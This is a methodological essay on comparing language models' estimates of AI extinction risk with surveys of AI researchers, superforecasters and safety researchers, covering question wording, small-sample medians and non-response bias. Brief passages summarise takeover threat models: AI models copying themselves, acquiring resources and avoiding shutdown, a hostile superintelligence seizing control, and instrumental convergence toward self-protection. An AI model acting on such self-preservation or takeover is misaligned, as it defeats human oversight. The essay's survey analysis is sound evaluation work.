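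For example, a model might assign a 3% probability to AI causing human extinction by 2100, 2% to AI causing it later, and 5% to people surviving but permanently losing control. It should answer 10% to ESPAI's question and 3% to the XPT's. An evaluator who compares the 10% with the XPT's results would report that the model is more than three times as pessimistic as the AI experts, even though its answer to the XPT's question equals their median.

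Some arguments that extinction is unlikely also don't apply to disempowerment. XPT participants who thought extinction unlikely pointed out that millions of people live in remote places and that an AI system would have little reason to spend resources killing them. That is a reason to doubt that the population would fall below 5,000, but not a reason to doubt that humans would lose control.

ESPAI's 100-year question is closer to the XPT's, but it still includes disempowerment, and its deadline is a little over twenty years later. A later deadline can change forecasts considerably. In the survey after the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning cheap AI systems that can fully replace human labour, would arrive by 2070. On that assumption, the superforecasters' median forecast for human extinction was 1% by 2100 and 3% by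 2200, while the AI experts' median rose much less, from 6% to 7%. No single factor therefore converts a forecast for 2100 into one for a later date, so, as with the different versions of ESPAI's question, the model has to answer the exact XPT question.

### Percentages and "1 in X"

In the experiment mentioned earlier, the institute first asked 912 college graduates to answer in percentages. Their median was 5% for human extinction by 2100 from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI. The institute then showed people from the same sample ten examples of probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a death from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn baby becoming US president (1 in 10,000,000). It asked them to fill in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". The median fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and to 1 in 30 million for AI extinction, which is 600,000 times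 lower than 2%.

People who think that something is extremely unlikely may write 1% when they have to give a percentage, because smaller percentages are unfamiliar. But the examples, several of which were very rare events, may also have influenced the graduates' answers. The experiment changed the format and the examples together, so it can't separate their effects. Separating them would also require showing some people rare events with their chances in percentages, and others common events in the "1 in X" format, such as a die landing on five.

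The experiment also doesn't show which set of answers was better. Avital Morris, who wrote about the tournament's lessons with the institute, says that people usually treat tiny probabilities as zero, but when asked to think about an unlikely event, they treat its probability as much larger than it is. Forecasting research offers little help, since most of the evidence comes from questions where, as Karger puts it, the true answer lies between 20% and 80%.

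The change of format may affect experts and superforecasters less than the public, since many experts had a settled view before the tournament and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. But the effect on the graduates was so large that even a small part of it would matter. If the change lowered the AI experts' answers by a factor of only 1,000, their 3% would become 0.003%.

Replying to the use of this experiment against ESPAI, Katja Grace accepts that answers of 0% or 1% may stand for tiny numbers, but argues that an answer of 5% can't plausibly do so. This is a good argument against the idea that researchers were merely rounding, because someone who believes the chance is one in a million and has to give a whole percentage will write 0 or 1. It is less persuasive against the idea that the format helps to create the opinion. The graduates' median for extinction from any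 cause was also 5%, and it still fell to 1 in 15 million. The researchers' number could fall in the same way if they are as unsure of it as the graduates seem to have been of theirs.

For a comparison with the XPT's main results, the model should answer in percentages and be allowed to use decimals. The superforecasters' median for 2030 was 0.0001%, which a model limited to whole numbers cannot match.

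### Whether accuracy can choose between the groups

Neither the AI experts nor the superforecasters proved much better at forecasting, so accuracy gives a user little reason to take one group's distribution and ignore the other's. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checks participants' forecasts on the 38 questions with known answers and finds the two groups about equal overall. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the gap between the most and least accurate groups was 0.18 standard deviations and could easily be chance. Individual forecasters in both groups did far better than the educated public but failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and predicting that current trends would continue.

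On AI progress the groups were not equal. The institute checked how much probability they had given to what AI systems went on to achieve on three standard tests and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best secondary-school mathematicians:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
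| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The superforecasters and the experts both expected slower progress than there was, and the superforecasters were further off every time. The superforecasters assigned an average probability of 9.7% to the actual outcomes, and the experts assigned 24.6%.

This is some reason to prefer the experts' 3% to the superforecasters' 0.38%, but not a strong one. All four results depend heavily on how fast language models and related systems improved, so they are closer to one test than to four. Specialists also expected faster progress than superforecasters did in climate technology. They forecast that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters forecast $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts may tend to expect rapid progress in their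 own field, and in AI that may happen to have been right.

A forecaster can also be right about what AI will be able to do but wrong about whether it will kill people. Both groups expected very capable AI this century, the experts by 2046 and the superforecasters by 2060. They disagreed much more about its consequences. The experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, while the superforecasters gave 2% to 3%. Even assuming AGI arrives by 2070, the superforecasters gave a median 1% chance of extinction by 2100, and the AI experts gave 6%. If AI progress has been faster than the superforecasters expected, their own reasoning suggests a higher estimate, but not one as high as the experts'.

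Karger's account helps explain why short-run accuracy was almost uncorrelated with estimates of long-run risk. His team compared the third of participants most worried about AI with the third least worried, and found hardly any short-run questions on which their median forecasts differed much. When both groups expect the same result, it can't show which group is right about extinction. The questions due in 2030 may be a little more informative. One asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the chance at 1% and experts at 9%.

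When the organisers asked about extinction from natural causes, such as asteroids, experts and superforecasters gave almost the same answer, about 0.004%. It therefore seems unlikely that the gap on AI arises because experts give higher numbers to every danger, whether because worrying about risks is their job or because they handle small probabilities badly. However, forecasters can estimate the asteroid risk from a long record of impacts, and they have no similar record for AI.

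Until there is a better way than short-run accuracy to tell which group is more reliable, researchers should report where the model's answer falls in each group's distribution. They shouldn't assume that the truth lies between the two groups' forecasts, since Karger warns that both groups may be too high or both too low.

### The sceptics and the concerned

After the XPT, some people suspected that the two sides had failed to agree because they hadn't engaged properly with each other. In 2023 the institute tested this by bringing together 11 people sceptical about AI risk and 11 concerned about it. According to Karger, they spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject and mostly came to understand each other's arguments. The concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at about 25% and the sceptics at about 0.1%, and the two groups' estimates moved very little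 towards each other.

The participants also looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change their minds. They considered what might become known by 2030, such as whether an independent evaluator would conclude that AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics gave such a finding about a 1% chance and said it would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1%. The participants expected that even the best of the short-run questions could close only about one percentage point of the gap.

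The two groups agreed more about the distant future. Both gave roughly a 90% chance that AI systems would outperform humans in at least 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. When the institute asked about the next 1,000 years and a wider set of bad outcomes, including the loss of half the population together with a large fall in wellbeing, the concerned group's median was 40% and the sceptics' was 30%. Much of the dispute was therefore about when the danger would come, although the wider set of outcomes explains some of the rise in the estimates. A sceptic who answers 0.1% to a question about this century could still give a high answer to a question like ESPAI's, which has no deadline.

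The 22 participants don't make a usable reference distribution. The institute chose them because they disagreed, so the half who were sceptics don't show how common scepticism is. They are more useful for interpreting a model's answers. If a model gives a low risk estimate for 2100, evaluators can ask it about a longer period to find out whether its answers imply that AI is safe or only that the danger is far off.

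### Newer panels

XPT participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT was released. The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) suits current comparisons better, because it repeatedly surveys a standing panel of experts and superforecasters. But critics noticed that, for some LEAP questions, the institute asked what the panelists would say about an event and reported the answers as probabilities of the event itself. The institute has since corrected this.

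The distinction matters when people might dispute what caused a catastrophe. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 5% chance that AI will cause a disaster on a given scale, but expects that most panelists would blame something else in 40% of such cases. She should give a 3% chance that most panelists will say AI caused it. A model that answers 5% when asked whether AI will cause such a disaster agrees with her, but it would look more pessimistic if its answer were compared with her published forecast of 3%.

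A 2026 Delphi study surveyed 272 experts, many more than the XPT's 30 AI specialists. Experts in a Delphi study answer in several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds, so their final answers are not independent either. The 2026 study also defines catastrophe differently from the XPT, which used the death of a tenth of humanity, and from ESPAI, which used extinction or disempowerment. The 2026 study's percentages can therefore serve as a reference only for a model that has answered that study's own question.

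## Taking a distribution from polls of AI safety researchers

AI safety researchers study the danger professionally, and they usually give it a higher probability than ESPAI's respondents or the XPT's AI experts do. In three polls that asked them for probabilities, the medians ran from 5% to 30%, depending on the question, so a model's answer of 10% could be typical of safety researchers or rather optimistic by their standards. The polls are also small, and people disagree about whether safety researchers give higher numbers because they know more or because of the kind of person who joins the field.

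### Polls that ask for a probability

In May 2021 Rob Bensinger, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), sent two questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk. They were at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind, the Future of Humanity Institute, the Center for Human-Compatible AI and Open Philanthropy, or had recently left OpenAI. Forty-four answered. Both questions asked for the probability that the future will be "drastically less" valuable than it might have been. In one, the cause was "humanity not doing enough technical AI safety research". In the other, it was AI systems "not doing/optimizing what the people deploying them wanted/intended".

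These questions cover more than extinction. A future in which people live well but miss most of what they could have achieved might also count. One respondent gave 50% for the question about AI systems but added that on a narrow reading the answer would be more like 15%.

Clarke, Carlier and Schuett had polled a similar group in August 2020 and published part of the results in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* in June 2021. They invited 135 researchers, some from about a dozen organisations and others from elsewhere, and 75 answered. They asked for the chance of an existential catastrophe due to AI, which included extinction and any other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential.

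In the most recent poll, from February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small event for leaders in the field, asked attendees for "the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". The results cover the 59 people who agreed to have their answers published. The question doesn't mention AI, so either outcome would also count if a nuclear war caused it, and one respondent was thinking mainly of that kind of disaster when considering extinction.

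| Poll | Answers | What the question asked about | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bensinger, May 2021 | 44 | Far worse future, from too little technical safety research | 20% | 30% |
| Bensinger, May 2021 | 44 | Far worse future, from AI not doing what its deployers intended | 30% | 40% |
| Clarke and colleagues, August 2020 | 75 | Existential catastrophe due to AI, at any time | 10% | 23% |
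| Clarke and colleagues, August 2020 | 75 | Existential catastrophe due to AI, within 50 years | 5% | 12% |
| Summit, February 2026 | 59 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause, before 2100 | 25% | 34% |

Bensinger's median of 30% and Clarke's median of 10% are hard to reconcile. Clarke's question should have drawn the higher answers, because it covered deliberate misuse of AI and wars that AI makes worse, as well as AI systems that don't do what people intended.

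Some of the gap probably comes from who answered. Five of Bensinger's respondents said they worked at MIRI, and their mean answer to the question about AI systems was 80%. Without them, the poll's mean would drop from 40% to about 35%. Only one person in Clarke's poll named MIRI as an employer.

The answer format may also have mattered. Bensinger let people write any number, while Clarke's respondents picked from a list with fourteen options below 10% and only two above 90%, which may have made low answers look normal. Bensinger also suspected that some of his respondents had followed an online discussion in which he argued that the risk was high. AI Impacts randomly assigned people to its three extinction questions, but nobody randomly assigned people to these two polls, so we can't tell how much each difference contributed.

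The field's reputation can't replace a poll, because even insiders misjudge their colleagues' views. Bensinger had predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five of the organisations would put the chance of a disaster like the one in his first question above 10%. Among the 19 respondents he could check this on, 58% did. But five of the six forum readers who recorded forecasts of that question's median guessed too low. A language model that has read what insiders write in public may also err in either direction.

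### Polls that ask for opinions

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* reports a survey by Severin Field, who emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written NeurIPS papers, and got 111 answers. Respondents rated how well they knew eight technical concepts and how far they agreed with nine statements about AI risk, on a scale from 1 to 5. They were not asked for probabilities.

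About two-thirds of the respondents were academics. Only 9% worked in safety, and most of these were recruited from a Cambridge fellowship that also funded the study. The safety researchers' answers still differed markedly from the academics'. On whether "catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated", the safety researchers averaged 1.57 and the academics 3.27. On whether we can always turn off AIs that behave badly, the averages were 1.29 and 2.93.

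Those averages seem to come from seven people. When seven people answer in whole numbers, their average must be a multiple of one seventh, such as 11/7, or about 1.57. All nine of the safety researchers' averages fit this pattern, which would be very unlikely with most other group sizes.

The whole sample's answers are a better guide to the views of AI researchers than to those of safety researchers. In that sample, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% agreed that these risks are generally overstated. If the same people answered both items, at least a fifth of them agreed with both, so a model that does the same is no more inconsistent than those experts.

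AE Studio, a technology company, polled about 125 alignment researchers in 2024 by posting a form on LessWrong, a forum where many of them write. It had no invitation list, so nobody can calculate a response rate. Only about 40% of respondents had been involved in the field for two years or more. Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop report in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* that respondents generally didn't think alignment research was on track to solve the problem. Respondents also tended to reject the idea that advancing AI and working on alignment are mutually exclusive, and roughly two-thirds supported pausing or slowing AI development.

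O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked in *Expert Survey* which of 105 areas of research on AI reliability and security would help most. They invited 515 researchers between December 2024 and February 2025, and 53 answered. For each area they chose to rate, respondents said how far they agreed that solving its main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. They also said whether an extra $10 million over two years would bring measurable progress.

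A survey with 53 respondents and 105 areas gets very few ratings for most areas. The top-ranked area, predicting what new abilities larger models will have, got a perfect 5 for importance from all three people who rated it. If a fourth had given it a 3, it would have dropped to a tie for fourth. The area with the most ratings, detecting abilities that a model hides or that nobody has measured, had 16.

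### Whose view counts

For at least a decade, people who specialise in the long-run risks of AI have given higher estimates of those risks than people who build it. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* cites a survey that Müller and Bostrom ran in 2012–2014, in which people in the philosophy of AI and other speculative fields put the chance of an existential catastrophe at around 20%, while technical AI researchers put it at around 7%.

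One explanation is that the specialists know the arguments better, and Field's survey offers some support for this. People who knew more about instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems will tend to protect themselves whatever their main goal is, were less likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated. Among people who knew well or fairly well what scalable oversight is (methods for supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that we can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Field concludes that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it.

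The survey is weak evidence here, though. The correlation between familiarity with instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim that the risks are overstated was 0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that opinion (0.23 squared). The safety researchers may have produced much of that correlation, since they were both familiar with the concepts and worried. If their familiarity was 1.5 standard deviations above everyone else's, seven such people in a sample of 86 would produce a correlation of about 0.16 even if familiarity made no difference among the others. Recalculating the correlation without them would be a simple check.

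The survey is also easy to misquote because its abstract misdescribes one result. Only 21% of respondents knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, while 63% had never heard of it or had heard only the name. The abstract gives the 21% as the share who "had heard of" it.

The rival explanation is that people become safety researchers because they are worried. Suppose 1,000 people study the same arguments equally carefully, and 100 of them conclude that the risk is high. Half of those 100 then go into AI safety, but only 1% of the others do. The field now has 50 worried members and nine unworried ones, so 85% of it thinks the risk is high, compared with 10% of the original 1,000. A poll of the field would wrongly suggest near-consensus among well-informed people.

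Critics made a similar objection to the summit survey. They said the organisers had invited people partly because of their outlook and given them essays by prominent figures to read. The organisers accepted that the survey probably overrepresents people who already think the risk deserves attention. They doubted that the reading had much influence, since many attendees had already considered the questions and had probably answered them before seeing most of the essays.

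People can be very worried about AI risk without having professional knowledge of it. Attending a talk on the subject doesn't make someone a specialist, but the Harvard audience in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* gave a mean answer of 50.5% before the event began, well above the mean in any of the safety polls.

However, selection has limits as an explanation. Someone who puts the risk at 2% might still think it worth a career because the stakes are so high, and one of Bensinger's respondents gave almost exactly that answer. Joining the field may therefore require a non-negligible estimate, but not one as high as 25%. Selection also affects ESPAI's sample. People who think advanced AI may kill everyone have a reason not to build it, which would make the researchers in that sample less worried than people who had studied the question without choosing a career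 in AI.

The same problem arises among AI researchers. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. Academics were more sceptical than researchers at the leading companies that this automation would lead to explosive growth. The company researchers may know more about what the newest systems can do, but they have also chosen to work at companies that expect enormous progress.

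### What evidence could separate the two explanations

The best test would be an experiment in which researchers pick AI scientists at random, pay some of them to spend several months studying the arguments for and against AI risk, and pay the rest to study something unrelated. If the first group's estimates rose towards those of safety researchers, knowledge would explain at least part of the gap. If their estimates didn't change, selection would be a more likely explanation.

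Field ran a very small version of this, randomly giving each survey respondent one of four texts, each taking less than five minutes to read. Three were warnings about technology, including one by Stuart Russell on alignment, and the fourth was a magazine article that avoided the subject of existential risk. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but not by enough to rule out chance.

That result is weak evidence about whether longer study would change minds. Only 87 people continued past the reading, so about 22 read each text. With groups that small and opinions that varied, two groups' average ratings would have to differ by about 0.7 points on the five-point scale for chance to be an unlikely explanation. Five minutes of reading would rarely produce a difference that large, even if years of reading would.

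The 11 sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project barely changed their estimates of AI risk even after many hours of discussion. This counts against the idea that sceptics only need to hear the arguments. But the group was small, and the institute chose its members because they were sceptical, so they may have been harder to persuade than most AI researchers.

It would also help to ask people for their estimates of the risk before they join the field and again some years later. If their estimates were already 25% when they applied, the work didn't make them so worried. Such a study would have to keep following people who left. If those who decide the risk is small tend to find other jobs, the remaining researchers will look worried even if studying the subject usually reassures people.

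None of the polls did this, but Clarke's came closest. It found that 69% of respondents thought a hostile superintelligence quickly taking over the world was less likely than they had thought in their first year in the field. So learning more doesn't make safety researchers more worried about every scenario. But the respondents were recalling their earlier views, and Clarke and colleagues point out that they may just have come to think that another disaster would happen first.

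The existing evidence therefore doesn't settle how much of the gap comes from knowledge and how much from selection. An evaluator can still say that a model's answer resembles those of safety researchers, but would need evidence from outside these polls to say that it resembles the best-informed view.

### What thirty answers can show

Even if we set this dispute aside, a small poll gives only a rough estimate of a group's median. With 30 answers ranked from lowest to highest, an approximate 95% interval for the median runs from the 10th answer to the 21st.

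To see why, suppose we draw 30 people at random from a large group. Ignoring ties for now, each person's answer has a 50% chance of being below the group's median. The median lies between the 10th and 21st answers if at least 10 and at most 20 of the 30 answers are below it. The interval therefore misses the median only as often as 30 coin tosses give nine or fewer heads or nine or fewer tails.

Of the 2³⁰ (about 1.07 billion) equally likely sequences of 30 tosses, about 23 million have nine or fewer heads, a chance of 2.1%. The chance of nine or fewer tails is the same, so the interval contains the median about 95.7% of the time. Narrowing it to the 11th and 20th answers would reduce that to about 90%. Ties between answers can't make the interval less likely to contain the median.

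This method needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution, which is useful when the answers are as lopsided as estimates of AI risk. Here is an invented poll of 30 safety researchers, in per cent:

1, 2, 2, 3, 5, 5, 5, 8, 10, **10**, 10, 15, 15, 20, 20, 20, 25, 30, 30, 40, **50**, 50, 50, 60, 70, 75, 80, 90, 90, 95

The median is 20%, since the 15th and 16th answers are both 20%. The 10th answer is 10% and the 21st is 50%, so the interval runs from 10% to 50%. This poll gives good reason to think that the group's median is above ESPAI's 5% from 2023, but it doesn't show that the median is above the 10% from December 2024.

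For larger polls, the interval can be approximated as running from rank n/2 − 0.98√n to rank n/2 + 1 + 0.98√n, where n is the number of answers. For 30 answers this gives 9.6 and 21.4, which round to the 10th and 21st. For the 1,321 answers to ESPAI's general extinction question, it gives the 625th and 697th. The interval covers the middle 40% of the answers in the small poll and about the middle 5% in the large one.

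The median is even less certain for subgroups. For the five MIRI respondents in Bensinger's poll, even an interval from the lowest answer to the highest would contain the median of a larger group only 94% of the time, so no pair of their answers can give a 95% interval.

These calculations cover only the luck of a random draw, so they make no allowance for non-response bias.

### Which model answers would stand out

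A model's answer can lie outside the interval for the median and still be ordinary. In the invented poll, 5% is outside the interval of 10% to 50%, but three of the 30 researchers gave that answer and four gave a lower one. To call an answer unusual, we need to know how many people in the group would answer that way.

Suppose the model answers 10%. Eight of the 30 researchers, or 27%, gave lower answers. With a sample this small, the share of the whole field below 10% could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 46%. So the poll can't show whether the model is among the most optimistic fifth of the field or close to the middle.

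Even an answer of 2% would be hard to call unusual. Three of the 30 researchers answered 2% or less, so the share of the whole group that would answer that low could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 27%.

An answer of 0.1% is below every answer in the poll. If 10% of the group would answer that low, the chance that a random sample of 30 people would include none of them is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. So we can be fairly confident that fewer than one in ten safety researchers would answer 0.1% or less. The same reasoning applies to a model that answers 99%.

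The summit poll supports a slightly stronger claim because it has 59 answers, the lowest of which was 5%. If the respondents were a random draw from the field's leaders, a model's answer of 1% to the same question would be lower than the answers of about 95% of those leaders. An answer of 10% would be in the lowest quarter, since a quarter of the poll's answers were about 14% or less, but that would not be unusual.

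A poll of this size also can't show which of three models answering 15%, 20% and 30% most closely resembles safety researchers, because all three answers are well within the range where the group's median might lie.

### What the small polls add

The small polls are worth using for their questions. ESPAI has a few items on alignment, but it doesn't ask how an AI catastrophe would come about. Clarke's survey does. It asked respondents to assume that an existential catastrophe due to AI had happened, and to give the probability of each of these causes:

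- a single hostile AI system that quickly becomes able to take over the world
- several AI systems that have accidentally learned to seek influence and then fail catastrophically
- AI systems that pursue easily measured goals in place of what people care about, so that humans permanently lose some of their influence
- a war that AI made possible or made worse
- deliberate misuse of AI
- anything else

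The medians for the five named causes were all between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "anything else" was 20%. Individual researchers divided the probability much less evenly, and each cause had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more. Respondents also weren't sure of their answers, with a median confidence of 2 on a scale from 0 (picking at random) to 6 (as certain as about the odds of a fair die).

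These answers can show differences between models that a single extinction estimate doesn't. Two models might both put the risk at 10%, one mainly because of a sudden takeover and the other mainly because of war. The middle half of Clarke's respondents gave the sudden takeover between 5% and 20% of the total risk. An answer of 80% would be a minority view among these researchers, even if the model's overall estimate were typical.

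The model has to answer in the same format as the surveyed researchers. Kauk's models named loss of control as the most likely cause in 88% of their answers. Clarke's median respondent gave the first three causes on the list, which all involve AI systems pursuing the wrong goals, a total of 50%. These figures are compatible, because someone who puts 50% on loss of control and 25% each on war and misuse will name loss of control every time if allowed only one answer.

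Clarke's survey also asked what the risk would be if people aligned with effective altruism and related movements put no more work or money into AI safety and governance. Under that assumption, the median estimate rose from 10% to 25%. The respondents were largely estimating the value of their own community's work, so their answers are an odd standard for judging a model. But the comparison could show whether a model's answers reflect the same confidence in the field's work.

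AE Studio's survey allows a different comparison because respondents gave both their own views and their estimates of what the alignment community believed. Most did not expect AGI within five years but thought their colleagues did. Evaluators could put both questions to a model. If it answers that alignment researchers expect AGI within five years, it may have learned the community's mistaken belief about its own views. The survey responses date from 2024, so evaluators should ask the model about opinion at that time.

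There are few such items. Bensinger's poll, Clarke's survey and the summit question together provide 12 questions about the probability of a catastrophe or of its cause. Field adds nine statements to agree or disagree with, and AE Studio adds a modest number about alignment. O'Brien's list is much longer, but its respondents were asked to judge research, not to predict what AI will do. The organisers invited many of them because they had written important papers in the listed areas, and encouraged them to rate only the areas they knew. Interpretability researchers may therefore have supplied most of the ratings for interpretability, which would be the same problem of selection by entry on a smaller scale.

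The individual answers aren't always available. Bensinger and AE Studio published theirs in anonymised form, so a user can find where a model's answer ranks among them. Clarke and colleagues released only abbreviated results, so for the questions about causes a user has only medians, a few percentages and measures of spread.

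## Allowing for the experts who did not answer

Most of the people AI Impacts invites to its surveys don't reply. Grace and colleagues give response rates of 17% for 2022 and 15% for 2023, and AI Impacts describes the 2016 rate as somewhat higher. The rate fell to 10% in December 2024. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 replies and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. Saying that a model's answer of 10% is ordinary among AI researchers is therefore also a claim about the nine in ten who didn't reply.

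The 2024 response rate is slightly uncertain because 472 of the replies (23%) came from people invited by mistake. If about 23% of those who did not reply were also invited by mistake, the response rate among the intended recipients was still about 10%.

Low response rates are common in surveys of this kind. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 surveys with a median response rate of 26%, and an expected rate of about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. AI Impacts points to a 2025 survey of AI researchers by O'Donovan and colleagues, which was 53% larger than the 2023 wave but had a response rate of only 4%. So ESPAI does fairly well for a survey of busy people. But the other surveys may be biased too, so a comparatively good response rate doesn't make ESPAI's respondents representative.

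### Why a low response rate permits bias

Suppose AI Impacts invites 1,000 researchers and 100 answer, 50 of whom put the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment at 10% or more. If 450 of the 900 who did not answer would also put it at 10% or more, the survey's figure of 50% is exactly right, despite the 10% response rate. If only 270 of them would, the true share is 32% and the survey overstates it by 18 percentage points.

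The error is the share of people who didn't answer multiplied by the difference between those who answered and those who didn't. Here that is 0.9 × 20 points, or 18 points. With a 90% response rate, the same difference would cause an error of only 2 points. A low response rate magnifies any such difference, but it is not evidence that one exists.

Some fields set a minimum response rate because researchers usually don't know how the people who answered differ from those who did not. A commenter on AI Impacts' forum post about the 2023 results points out that the medical journal JAMA asks for a response rate above 60%, and the BMJ for one above 65%. Such a rule limits the bias from people ignoring a questionnaire, but it doesn't help if the people who receive it are already unrepresentative.

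### A self-selected audience

A survey can pass the journals' test for response rates and still have a self-selected sample. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a survey of people who chose to attend a talk at Harvard by Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote. Of about 180 attendees, 129 filled in the survey before the talk, a response rate of 72%. Among the 89 who also completed it afterwards, the mean risk estimate before the talk was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% for ESPAI's general extinction question in 2023.

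The changed wording and answer format probably explain some of that gap. The organisers, including Soares, told people to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention", which removed regulation as a reason for optimism. They also offered seven answer ranges, five of them above 20%, which may have made high answers look normal. The study can't separate these effects from the effect of who attended.

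Another question in the survey allows a cleaner comparison because other polls used exactly the same wording. It asked whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Before the talk, 93% of the audience agreed, compared with 70% of US voters in a 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. People who agreed outnumbered the rest by about 13 to 1 in the audience and about 2.3 to 1 among the voters. If the audience came from a public with the voters' opinions, people who agreed must have been nearly six times as likely as the rest to attend and answer. This figure is rough because the polls differ in year and population, but it shows how strong selection can be when an event's title states its conclusion.

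### The charge against ESPAI

Critics suspect that a milder version of this happens with ESPAI. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quoted several of them in 2024, though they mostly objected to the questions rather than the sample. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part because he thought many were written from an "AI-doomer" perspective. If other sceptics did the same, the survey is missing people with low estimates.

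But people also ignore surveys for reasons unrelated to their views on risk. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation because she generally doesn't answer strangers who email asking her to do more work. She suspects such surveys attract junior people and people who are keen to be heard. Some critics do answer. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part but later regretted it, saying the survey emphasises "baseless speculation about human extinction".

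The forum commenter says that worried researchers answer more often, which none of the three quite says. The commenter argues that many AI researchers aren't concerned about the risks, so they may never have opened the survey, and that they would have answered it differently.

Another survey offers little support for this. Portfolio mentions a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, probably the one by O'Donovan and colleagues, judging by its size. Only 3% of its respondents named existential risk as their main concern when answering in their own words. As Portfolio notes, this doesn't contradict ESPAI, since a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 10% and still worry more about something else. The study's response rate was also only 4%, which makes it a poor check on a survey with a rate of 10% or 15%.

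### How well AI Impacts' replies hold up

AI Impacts' first reply is that the invitation was vague. The 2023 email described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. It went to 18,459 working addresses, and 3,270 people opened the survey, of whom 492 left without answering anything. So about 97% of the people who didn't take part never saw a question and had only the invitation to go on. Even if all 492 who left were unworried, counting them would lower the worried share on the general extinction question only from 47% to 40%.

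The email did contain clues, however, since it named some of the organisers and their institutions and linked to past surveys. AI Impacts replies that the linked pages don't emphasise extinction, and that the median for "extremely bad" outcomes was the same in 2023 as in 2016, when fewer people could have recognised the survey.

I find this reply fairly convincing for 2023 but weaker for the 2024 wave, because people who already knew the survey could largely tell what it was about despite the vague email. By then the press had reported the 2023 results under headlines about a 5% chance that AI would wipe out humanity. AI Impacts also wrote to authors at the same six venues as before, so many of them had probably received an earlier invitation.

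AI Impacts also paid people, which gave them a reason to answer unrelated to their opinions. Before the main survey in 2023, it offered $50 to one pilot group of about 1,000 people and nothing to another. The paid group answered at a substantially higher rate, so AI Impacts decided to offer everyone payment. Larger payments may not raise the response rate further. A reply on the forum, apparently by Katja Grace, says an offer of $100 in the previous survey had, if anything, lowered it.

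Payment probably reduces the effect of experts' opinions on who responds but doesn't remove it, because someone who thinks a survey is harmful is unlikely to take it for $50. Comparing the two pilot groups' answers could test this. If the people who needed payment gave much the same answers as those who volunteered, interest in the subject would matter less. But if 75 people in the paid group and 50 in the unpaid group answered the general question, the share who were worried would have to differ by about 18 percentage points between the groups for the difference to be unlikely to be due to chance.

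The third reply is that few people dropped out. In 2023, 95% of those who answered anything finished the survey. AI Impacts considers the worst case, in which the missing people were always the least concerned. The true medians for its two kinds of extinction question would then be at the 47.5th and 45th percentiles of the recorded answers, which are both still 5%, so dropouts don't explain the 2023 medians. In 2022, however, 27% did not finish, and if they were all the least concerned, the true median would be at about the 31st percentile of the finishers' answers.

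AI Impacts also takes the high completion rate as evidence about people who never started the survey. It argues that if questions on extinction put many researchers off, more people would have quit on reaching them. This argument is less persuasive because respondents reached the questions devoted to extinction near the end, when they had already done most of the work for their $50. People who objected strongly could have chosen not to start.

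The fourth reply draws on public information that Grace and colleagues looked up for random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. People working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average, and people in Asia were 84% as likely. Most of these traits had no statistically significant link to opinions about advanced AI. But people who took their first degree in Asia gave higher estimates of extinction risk, so the bias could be in the opposite direction from the one critics suggest.

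Experts who answer a survey can have similar demographics to those who don't and still hold different opinions. Suppose half of all men and half of all women are worried, and worried people of both sexes are twice as likely to answer as others. Two-thirds of the respondents will be worried, but comparing response rates by gender won't reveal the bias because men and women will respond at the same rate.

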